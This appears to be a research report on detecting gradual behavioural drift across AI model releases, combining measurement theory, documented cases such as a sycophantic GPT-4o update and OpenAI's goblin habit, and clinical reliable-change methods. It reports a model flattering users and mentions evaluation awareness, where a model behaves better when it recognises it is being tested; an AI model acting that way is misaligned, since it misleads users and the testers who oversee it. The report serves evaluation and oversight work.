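# Detecting slow behavioural drift across AI model versions when self-reports and graders also change

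## What is slow drift, and why is it hard to see?

Slow behavioural drift is an unintended change in what an AI model does, or can do, that builds up across the versions its developer releases. This report covers large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece and now answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. A version is one released or candidate model in a developer's series, together with its settings and weights. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Versions follow one another quickly. Anthropic released five versions of its Claude Opus model between February and September 2026, according to *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026).

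Each release of a model could be slightly less honest than the one before, or slightly more willing to help with a harmful request, without anyone intending it and without any single change being large enough to cause alarm. A developer can check for this by testing the model, having another model score the answers, or asking the model about itself, but all of these methods can change along with the model.

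### How a developer makes the next version

Few developers publish their whole training process, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes it for six models. Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of web text, code and scientific writing. The largest of the six models trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues on a smaller and more carefully chosen set. In post-training, the team trained five separate copies of the largest model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the outcomes, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each copy specialised in one area, such as search or following instructions. The team then merged the weights of the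 five copies and closed the remaining gaps with a last round of training on demonstrations.

Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights, so training aimed at one ability can disturb another. The team also ran tests throughout, partly to catch regressions, and used the results to decide on later data and training. This is sensible, but it makes the tests part of the process that produces the model.

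### Three things called drift

People use the word "drift" for at least three different events. One is an unannounced change behind a single model name. A customer sends the same requests to the same model name in June and in August and gets different behaviour. The provider may have replaced the weights or changed the system that serves them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) documents such a shift under a nominally fixed version and concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior".

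Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set, can also cause drift. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of two open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Copies of the same model differed only in the content of the advice, so the cause of any drift between them was known.

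The main subject here is gradual change across named releases, where causes are harder to separate. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) followed four families of open models through three generations each and found larger score changes than noise would explain. They also caution that successive generations are not controlled variants of one model, because training data, instruction training, size and the way the model splits text into tokens may all change at once.

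Developers intend some of the changes between released versions, and a score does not show which ones. To call a difference drift, we have to compare it with what the developer set out to do. Whether a model seems to have become better or worse also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates that model slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, but better than Claude Mythos 5.

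### Testing a model, and asking it about itself

A behavioural test gives a model fixed prompts, scores its answers and turns the scores into a rate. Some tests are very simple. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked each of 44 models four times to pick a word, and 27 of them answered "serendipity" at least once. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester samples several answers to estimate how often a behaviour occurs.

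Kaplan's test of self-interest is a more detailed example of the usual form. It measures whether a model declines options that would expand its own resources, access or influence beyond what its task needs. The test has 30 questions in six wordings each, and the model answers each of the 180 prompts twice. A grader (an AI model that scores another model's answers) then classifies each reply as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging. The aligned rate is the percentage of replies classified as declining, which was 95.6% for one unmodified model when it reasoned before answering. The observed change between two versions is the difference between their aligned rates, in percentage points.

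A self-report is a model's description of its own behaviour, values or abilities. Self-reports are easy to collect, but Kaplan dismisses them as a drift detector because they are produced by the same weights that may have changed. Anthropic interviews its models about their circumstances before release, and Mythos 5.1 gave highly consistent ratings across interviews. The most frequent concern in its answers was that they might be positive only because of its training. Consistency does little to settle that concern, since a version whose conduct and self-description had shifted together would also give steady answers. The model's doubts come from the same weights, so a tester can't rely on them either.

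### The four parts of an observed change

When a later version scores differently from an earlier one on the same test, the difference has four possible parts:

**observed change = true change + effect of test exposure + grader change + noise**

In symbols, D = Δ + E + G + ε, where D is the later score minus the earlier one.

Δ is the change in the behaviour that the tester cares about. E is the effect of test exposure, which raises the later version's score without a matching gain in behaviour. It occurs when test items, or close variants of them, influence that version's training or the developer's choice among candidates. G is the change in score caused by a change in the grader. The developer may have replaced the grader with a newer model that applies a stricter or looser standard. The grader may also change while keeping the same name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit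 of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) infers that this happened to GPT-4o, which gave opposite results as an evaluator in May and June. The last term, ε, is noise, meaning random variation in which answers the model gave and which questions the test contained. On Kaplan's self-interest test, two samples from the same unchanged model typically differed by about 3 points.

Grader change can be far larger than the drift a developer is trying to detect. Guo had an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus review the same 183 research papers, and the share rated on the accept side fell by 52 percentage points. Because the papers were identical, Δ was zero and the whole drop came from the change of grader.

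In a hypothetical case, a developer has 1,000 questions that tempt a model to bluff, and records the share of honest answers. Version 1 scores 90%. Version 2 is actually 4 points less honest, but some of the questions were in its training data, and the developer has also switched to a newer grader that counts doubtful answers as honest.

| Part of the change | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| True change (Δ) | −4.0 |
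| Effect of test exposure (E) | +3.0 |
| Grader change (G) | +1.5 |
| Noise (ε) | −0.5 |
| Observed change (D) | 0.0 |

The release report shows 90% for both versions. When asked, version 2 describes itself as no less honest than version 1. If the same thing happened at each of the next three releases, true honesty would have fallen by 16 points in total while the reported figure stayed at 90%. A grader that becomes stricter can also raise a false alarm about a model that has not changed.

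The developer observes only D and cannot separate its four parts without extra measurements or a design that holds some of them at zero. Keeping the grader unchanged is one such design, because its constant biases largely cancel when the developer subtracts one score from the other.

The equation is a simplification. It assumes that the parts add up, but a grader may respond differently to the styles of different versions. Guo had two Opus versions rate each other's written reviews with the paper in view. Replacing the earlier version's reviews with the later version's lowered the accept share by 50 points when the earlier version did the rating, and by 23 points when the later one did. The equation also does not cover behaviour outside the test. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it does in ordinary use, so a version with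 more evaluation awareness could look improved for that reason alone. Kaplan had two AI judges rate how test-like his prompts looked, and their average rating was 6 out of 7.

### The patient who comes back every year

Clinicians face a similar problem when they test a patient with suspected memory decline year after year. Familiarity with the test can raise the patient's score (the practice effect) and offset part of a real loss. Some patients also lose awareness of their own deficit (anosognosia), so their self-reports become less reliable as the illness advances. Clinicians have ways to allow for both effects, and some of these can also be used for models.

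The comparison has firm limits, though. A new version is a different model, not the same individual grown older, and it may come from a fresh round of pre-training on different data and at a different size. No disease drives the changes, so they need not keep getting worse, and an ability that one version lost may return in the next. Anosognosia results from the patient's brain condition, and a model's self-report is similar only in that the deficit and the description of it share a source.

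A model also does not remember its last test. It is exposed to test items through training data or the developer's choices, so although a longer gap between tests might help a patient forget the items, it does not by itself reduce a model's exposure.

The remaining difference favours the person testing models. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts, so the same person cannot give a second, independent answer to the same question. A tester can collect thousands of independent answers from a model. A developer who has kept the old weights can also run versions 1 and 5 side by side, with the same questions and the same grader, while a clinician cannot go back and examine a patient as they were five years ago.

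*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts the reliable change index, a clinical measure that divides a change in score by the standard error of the difference that measurement noise alone would produce. Cacioli applied it to four models, each of which answered the same 2,000 questions ten times. He calls this an adaptation and "not a direct transplant" because he tests whether a model's chance of answering a particular question correctly has changed, rather than whether a person has changed.

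### Means, standard errors and power

The mean is the average score over all questions, and it can hide changes in the scores that make it up. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven traits changed by no more than the noise after harmful fine-tuning, while its self-interest component fell by about 18 points.

The standard error describes how far a mean is likely to stray by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, and the standard error as the typical gap between the score on this draw and the score on the whole pool. For answers that are simply right or wrong, with a share p right out of n independent questions,

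SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In the invented honesty test, p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, so the standard error is 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from about 88.1% to 91.9%. Each question counts as a full unit of evidence only if its answer is independent of the others. Kaplan asks each question in six wordings, which tend to draw similar answers, so he treats his 180 prompts as 30 units of evidence.

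Wang separates the noise in a model's test score into randomness in its answers and the luck of which questions are in the test. Asking each question several times and averaging reduces only the noise from the answers. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question four times instead of once halves the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds.

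Comparing two versions brings in two errors. If each version answers its own set of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 1.34 points when both are 0.95. A paired comparison gives both versions the same questions and looks at the difference on each one. Questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, and that shared part drops out:

SE(paired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r·SE₁·SE₂),

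where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. With r = 0.5 the standard error falls from 1.34 back to 0.95 points, at no extra cost. Wang's comparison is with school exams: a ten-point gap between two students means more if both sat the same paper.

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real change of a given size. The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. At that probability, and with a 5% false alarm rate, it equals about 2.8 standard errors. Under one plausible set of assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions.

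By this standard, the invented developer had a good test. Its paired standard error was 0.95 points, so it could detect a change of about 2.7 points and would nearly always have detected a fall of 4 if nothing else had changed. But the observed difference was zero, with a 95% interval from about −1.9 to +1.9, which excludes the real fall. The standard error covers only ε, so adding more questions of the same kind would have narrowed the interval without correcting the estimate.

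## What drift has been found between releases, and did developers catch it?

Most documented changes in released language models were sudden. They came with an update, a fault or a new setting, and users often complained before the developer's own tests showed a problem. There is much less evidence of slow change across several releases. The clearest example is a habit of mentioning goblins, which grew across OpenAI's models between late 2025 and spring 2026.

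### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, using the same prompts and low randomness. GPT-4's results changed considerably between the two snapshots; some got worse and others improved.

| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
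|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled numbers as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Correctly counted the "happy numbers" in a range (an arithmetic puzzle) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests after removal of extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Matched the reference answer on questions needing several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |
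| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Gave an opinion in response to survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answered sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |

Some of these changes are less serious than they look. The June version wrote better programs, but it put formatting marks around the code, which stopped it from running unedited. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points while 12.2% of the answers changed, so the June version corrected some old errors and made a larger number of new ones.

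Chen and colleagues also ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the opinion questions to measure how often its answers changed between runs. Answers changed 2.8% of the time for the March snapshot and 7.0% for June, compared with 27% between the two snapshots. Comparing an unchanged model with itself is called a null test, and these results make chance a very poor explanation for the much larger difference between snapshots.

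The prime-number result attracted the most attention and the strongest objection. In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March but only 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Always answering "prime" would score 100% on this test, and always answering "composite" would score 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On their reading, GPT-4 had changed its default answer and had never been good at the task. They distinguish a model's capabilities, which it gains in pre-training, from its behaviour, which developers change often and cheaply through fine-tuning.

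The 84.0% and 51.1% in the table come from the revised paper, which includes 500 composite numbers. The June figure fits the objection, because the model called 98.7% of the numbers composite and so was bound to score about 50% on a set that was half composite. A simple rule could also produce the March figure, although it looks more like real skill. The composite numbers were randomly sampled from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5, so a model that labelled those as composite and everything else as prime would score about 84%.

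Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with any factor below 30, which removed this shortcut. None of this proves that GPT-4 relied on it. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and judged the reasoning mostly sound. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the model tended to list the possible divisors without doing the divisions.

GPT-4's behaviour certainly changed. The June version stopped writing out its reasoning even when told to think step by step, and its average answer to the prime number questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. The evidence that it lost an ability is much weaker. For customers who switched from one snapshot to the other, the change came all at once, but two snapshots aren't enough to tell how it developed inside OpenAI.

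### Different behaviour under the same name

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations that started from 14 opening messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. Human and AI graders recorded good behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They weighted each behaviour by its strength.

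The team ran its conversations in early October 2025 and compared them with mid-August results for the same 14 openings. The August results came from SpiralBench, the project whose method the team had borrowed. Both sets used the same model name in OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model. ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and roughly the reverse in October.

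Fourteen conversations at each date would be weak evidence of a small change, but the reversal was very large. The older ChatGPT-4o behaved about the same at both dates, so a change in the simulated user or the grader is unlikely to explain it. The most likely explanation is an unannounced update. The changed model's name ends in "latest", and Kaplan notes that a provider can point such a name at newer versions. Nobody sampled the model between the two dates, so the change may have come in one step or several.

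Kirgis and colleagues also found that the API can be a poor guide to what ordinary users get. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website. A developer who carefully tracks only one could therefore miss a change in the other.

More frequent testing can show when a change happened. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. Each set-up scored 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, rated 15 hypothetical reforms, and gave its confidence and a short comment. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat interfaces and found three abrupt changes in the systems behind them.

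On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training knowledge instead of its usual January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer and its answers were less optimistic about the reforms. On one day in the middle of this period, it gave January again and its answers returned to normal. This suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name. Mistral's chatbot changed on the day the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface. Its comments became three to four times longer, and its confidence ratings fell by about one point on a five-point scale.

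The change in Claude Opus 5 was harder to spot. Its judgments became much more neutral on five of the seven days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The share of actions scored as zero rose from at most 2.5% to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at another. The model's comments kept their usual length, its description of itself did not change, and Vasilyev found no documented cause. He chose those five days only after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for doubt, but 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly when he compared all the days before the release with all the days after it.

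Vasilyev's results also show how a sudden change can look like gradual drift. For each chatbot, he calculated the average difference between scores a given number of days apart. For Mistral, this rose steadily from 0.67 points for consecutive days to about 1.0 points for days 25 apart. Most of the rise came from the single switch of interface. Only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spans the switch, but all five pairs 25 days apart do, so the average rises with the gap even if the system changed only once.

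In the other four set-ups, the same measure rose by only 0.06 to 0.14 points. This could be slow drift in the chatbots themselves, but they can search the web, so a month of news may also have contributed.

### Changes that passed the developers' checks

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of changes they failed to catch. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout in two days and began reversing it three days later.

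OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update had passed. The company ran the new model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small group of users received it in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to the old and new versions.

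The model generally did well on the fixed questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It released the model because of the positive user signals, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together made the model sycophantic. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also measured whether people liked the answers, so it was likely to favour the behaviour that the new reward had encouraged. A check on a new version is much less useful if it relies on the same signal as the training.

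In August and early September 2025, faults in the systems that ran Anthropic's models intermittently made Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Users noticed inconsistent answers, which at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic had identified the causes by 12 September, according to its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

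Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes Anthropic's explanation of why its evaluations missed the faults, which was partly that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result may therefore show little change even when a user watching the model work sees more errors. The faults were sudden and did not involve a new version, but customers could easily have mistaken the drop in quality for a worse model.

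Something similar happened in spring 2026, when users reported for weeks that Claude was getting worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and in related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, meaning how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium.
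- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The model forgot why it had made its choices and began to repeat itself.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail.

Each change was abrupt, but the changes affected different users at different times and together looked like a broad, uneven decline. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or its own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments happened to hide the bug from its staff. The length limit had also passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic did not find that the limit hurt performance until it removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

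The user reports were more useful than the tests in this case because they described real work in the product, under conditions that Anthropic had not reproduced. But they couldn't show the cause, and Anthropic did not recognise the problem sooner because the reports were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints.

Both companies changed their release checks afterwards. OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when the A/B results looked good. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changed Claude Code's instructions. It also said that more of its staff would use the public build, and that it would gradually roll out changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, with a waiting period. These measures should help most against sudden faults. A gradual rollout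 compares the new system with the previous one, so a small loss at each release could still pass every time.

### Slow change across releases

In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI describes a change that built up over several releases. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem especially alarming, but a larger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and another with GPT-5.5.

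The cause was a reward that OpenAI had used to train its models to adopt ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI examined, it scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problems. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, such mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the Nerdy personality as without it.

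The habit spread beyond the nerdy personality. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion when the model had no instruction to be nerdy. OpenAI also used its models' answers as examples for further training, and many of the examples for GPT-5.5 contained the creatures. This created a loop in which the reward made the habit more common in answers, and training on some of those answers made the next model more likely to repeat it. OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause.

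Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a developer could accidentally reward a more serious habit in the same way. The goblin habit was also unusually easy to track, because counting a word does not require a grader. Even so, OpenAI first looked because of complaints and one researcher's curiosity, and it found the cause only a few months later, after GPT-5.4 launched. A slow loss of honesty would be harder to track, because there would be no single word to count.

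Broader comparisons across releases show plenty of change but little sign of a steady direction. Fan and colleagues gave three generations of each of four model families the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation where only chance caused differences. Scores fell in 19 of the 40 comparisons between successive generations, so a newer generation was almost as likely to do worse on a given test as better.

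Slow drift should move a score in the same direction repeatedly. Each family has three scores on each test, which gives 20 series. In nine of them, the score moved in the same direction both times, and four of those nine were declines. Three scores in random order would do this a third of the time, or in about seven of the 20 series, so nine is not much evidence of a trend.

The largest repeated decline was in Google's Gemma models, whose scores on a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods fell from 44.8% to 35.2% and then to 29.7%. This could be a real loss of truthfulness, but the models also grew from 7 to 12 billion weights over the same period and changed in other ways. All the models in the study are small, and Fan and colleagues used modified forms of four of the five tests, though the truthfulness test was close to the original.

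Studies of models' political answers provide some evidence of gradual drift. Vasilyev summarises a study by Cen and colleagues (2025), who questioned twelve models almost daily during the 2024 US election season. They found both gradual drift and abrupt steps, and could link only some of the steps to known updates. He also describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues (2026), who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions every week for 36 weeks. Over time, the answers moved slightly to the right and contained more hedging. The rightward shift often coincided with new releases.

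Less is known about moral values. Kaplan cites a study by Naser (2026) that traced changes in moral values across releases of 14 models. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) presented short moral scenarios to models on six platforms and found mostly stable profiles, with a few exceptions. A stable average profile does not rule out change in a narrower trait, as Kaplan's own preliminary run showed for self-interest.

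### Deciding in advance what should change

Many of the changes above are hard to classify as drift, because the developer may have intended them. GPT-4's willingness to give opinions fell from 97.6% to 22.1% in three months, one of the largest changes in the table. Its June version often replied that an AI has no personal opinions, which may be what OpenAI wanted. Chen and colleagues suspected that stronger safety measures caused the fall in answers to sensitive questions, but as outsiders they could not check.

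*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures the personality of successive models against GPT-4o, which is fixed at zero. The chat version of GPT-5 scored +0.23 for verbosity and GPT-5.1 scored −0.85. GPT-5.3 came part of the way back, to −0.58. The margins of error are less than 0.1, so the changes are clearly larger than noise. Here too, we can't tell from the scores alone whether OpenAI meant to make its models that much briefer, or whether it overshot and then corrected itself.

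The sycophantic GPT-4o is easier to judge because OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The spec already discouraged sycophancy before the update came out, so the change was a failure by the company's own standard.

The standards used to judge a model can change too. Suppose a developer wants its next version to stop giving political opinions. A test that rewards direct answers will show a decline, even though the model is doing what the developer intended. If the developer rewrites the test to reward neutrality, the new version will appear to have improved, but nobody will be able to compare its score with the old one. It is better to keep the answers of both versions and score them all under both standards. The developer can then use the old standard to measure how far the behaviour moved and the new one to check whether it moved as planned.

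The developer also needs to write the plan down before it sees the results, because afterwards it is easy to argue that almost any change was desirable, especially with a release date approaching. A useful plan would list the behaviours that should change, with an expected direction and approximate size for each. It would also list the behaviours that should stay the same, with a limit on how much each may change before someone has to investigate.

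When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, its tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence in exchange for much shorter waits, and it explained the choice to users inside the product. Anthropic reversed the change after users disliked it, but it was a deliberate decision, not drift. Anthropic also deliberately limited answer length, but it did not plan for the resulting 3% drop on one evaluation. Under a written requirement that coding quality stay the same, that drop would have counted as a failure, but Anthropic would have had to run the broader tests before the release to catch it.

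## How do clinicians tell real change from noise, and does the method work for models?

A written limit on acceptable change is useful only if the developer can tell real change from noise. Clinicians have to do this for one patient at a time. Their standard tool, the reliable change index, came from psychotherapy research. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, objected that comparing groups' average scores in trials hid how differently individual clients had responded. The average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) has the same weakness.

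### From test reliability to an index of change

The index treats every observed score as a true score plus an error. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, sets out the steps. The first ingredient is the test's reliability, r, which is the correlation between two testings of the same people over an interval too short for real change. It is also the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people, so the remaining share, 1 − r, is error. If SD is the standard deviation of scores in the group, the typical error in one score (the standard error of measurement) is

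SEM = SD × √(1 − r).

Take a memory test with an SD of 15 and a reliability of 0.90. The SEM is 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores is then

S(diff) = √2 × SEM = 6.7 points.

The original 1984 formula for the Reliable Change Index left out the square root of two. *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025) credits Christensen and Mendoza with adding it in 1986. Without it, the usual cut-off would flag about 17% of unchanged patients instead of 5%.

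Suppose a patient scores 100 and, a year later, 92. The index is (92 − 100)/6.7 = −1.19. By convention, a change counts as reliable when the index is beyond ±1.96, a threshold that noise alone would cross in 5% of unchanged patients. Noise would also produce a difference of 8 points or more in about 23% of them, so the clinician cannot call this a decline.

The clinician cannot call the patient stable either, because only changes of more than 13 points count as reliable on this test. The true loss would have to be about 19 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

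Some neuropsychologists use a cut-off of ±1.645, which reduces the required change to 11 points and doubles the false alarm rate to 10%. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting*, a study of patients who received stents in a neck artery, used ±1.0. With that cut-off, noise alone would make about a third of unchanged patients look better or worse.

The choice of reliability figure matters just as much. The patient would need to change by 9.3 points if r = 0.95 and by 18.6 if r = 0.80. Many researchers use internal consistency, which measures how well a test's items agree within one sitting, because they can calculate it without testing anyone twice. Blampied cites McAleavey's argument that only retesting over a short interval gives the right figure, but considers the question unresolved. He warns that the SEM is not a fixed property of a test, because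 it depends on the group that took it. This dependence becomes a serious problem when the method is applied to language models.

A reliable change can still be unimportant, so Jacobson and Truax paired the index with a second criterion. In their example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a scale where people with the disorder average 40 and healthy people average 60. The index is 3.16, so the client has almost certainly improved. But 47.5 is below 50, halfway between the two groups' averages, so by that standard the client has not recovered. A developer's written limit on change similarly separates important changes from unimportant ones, because a large enough test can make even a trivial difference reliable.

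### Practice and regression to the mean

The calculation above assumes that an unchanged patient would score the same on average the second time. On many memory tests that is wrong. Suppose that stable people gain 6 points on the retest. The stenting study writes out the correction that Chelune and colleagues proposed in 1993, which subtracts the average gain of a control group from the patient's own change:

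(−8 − 6)/6.7 = −2.09.

The scores are the same as before, but the decline now counts as reliable. This result depends heavily on the estimated gain of 6 points. If the true gain were 5, the index would be −1.94 and the patient would count as unchanged. An average from 50 stable people would have a standard error of nearly 1 point, so the estimate could easily be off by that much.

This correction also gives everyone the same expected gain, whatever they scored the first time. People with very high scores usually had some good luck as well as high ability. Luck doesn't carry over to the next test, so their second scores tend to be closer to the average even if their ability hasn't changed, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Very low scores tend to rise for the same reason.

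McSweeny and colleagues (1993) illustrated a method that allows for both effects. The clinician fits a line that predicts the second score of stable people from their first, and then asks how far the patient falls from the prediction. If the first scores average 100 and both testings have the same spread, the slope equals the correlation between the two testings:

predicted score = 106 + 0.9 × (first score − 100).

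The typical error of this prediction is 15 × √(1 − 0.9²), or 6.5 points. Three patients who each lost 8 points now get different results:

| First score | Second score | Practice-corrected index | Predicted second score | Regression-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 62 | −2.09 | 79 | −2.60 |
| 100 | 92 | −2.09 | 106 | −2.14 |
| 130 | 122 | −2.09 | 133 | −1.68 |

The loss is most worrying in the patient who started at 70, whose score should have risen by 9 points. The fall in the patient who started at 130 no longer passes the 1.96 cut-off, because some of it was likely anyway.

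A negative regression-based score means that a patient did worse than expected, which can happen even if the raw score rose. In *Selective associations between cognitive practice effects and reactive balance adaptation*, 27 people with multiple sclerosis scored close to the expected result on three of four measures. On the fourth, total recall of a word list, they averaged 0.71 below the expected result. The p-value was 0.015, which is suggestive but not strong given that four measures were tested.

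*Deriving Reliable Change Statistics from Test–Retest Normative Data* (Hinton-Bayre, 2010) explains that all these methods compare the second score with a predicted one and divide the difference by a standard error. They differ in how they predict the score and which standard error they use. According to Blampied, no alternative to the original index has won general support, partly because the methods often give similar results.

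### Why a change is harder to measure than a score

A test can measure ability well and still measure change badly. Subtracting one score from another removes most of what is stable about a person, but it keeps the errors of both tests. If scores have the same spread on both occasions, then

reliability of the change = (r − c)/(1 − c),

where r is the reliability of the test and c is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions. With r = 0.90 and c = 0.80, the reliability of the change is only 0.50. If everyone declined by exactly the same amount, c would equal r and the differences between people's changes would be pure noise.

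In *Robust Cognitive Change*, Salthouse (2012) gave 783 adults three parallel versions of a set of cognitive tests on one occasion and again an average of 2.6 years later. This produced three separate measures of each person's change, all with low reliability. Averaging the three improved reliability, but it remained quite modest. For every ability except vocabulary, scores rose considerably more from one session to the next within an occasion than they changed over the years.

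When reliability is low, the index will miss many real changes, and a second pair of tests could rank the patients quite differently. The false alarm rate does not rise, because the index already allows for noise. On one word-learning test in *Assessing Cognitive Change and Quality of Life 12 Months After Epilepsy Surgery*, a patient's total over all repetitions of the list had to fall by about 18 points to count as a reliable decline, even at the more lenient 1.645 cut-off.

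With many patients, a clinician can learn something from the number of flags even when each one is doubtful. *Cognitive Outcomes After Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for the Treatment of Late-Life Depression* compared the share of patients who passed the limit on each test with the 5% expected by chance. On most tests, the share was consistent with chance, but on a word-learning test, 30 of 150 patients (20%) improved reliably. Some of those 30 were probably false alarms, but others must have been real improvements.

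### Two thousand questions in place of patients

Cacioli treated each test question as a patient. He used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, taking 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. He compared models across a minor update, from Meta's Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and across a new generation, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. All four models are small, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

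Each question's score was the share of a model's ten answers that were correct. To estimate reliability, Cacioli repeatedly split the ten answers into two sets of five and correlated the two sets of scores across all questions. The reliabilities were very high, from 0.966 to 0.996. Based on these, the standard error of the difference was 0.085 for Llama and 0.055 for Qwen, which gave cut-offs of 0.167 and 0.107. Because scores move in steps of 0.1, a score had to change by at least two answers in ten to exceed either cut-off.

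Cacioli then left out the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. The remaining ones showed large movements in both directions:

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 2,000 questions | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
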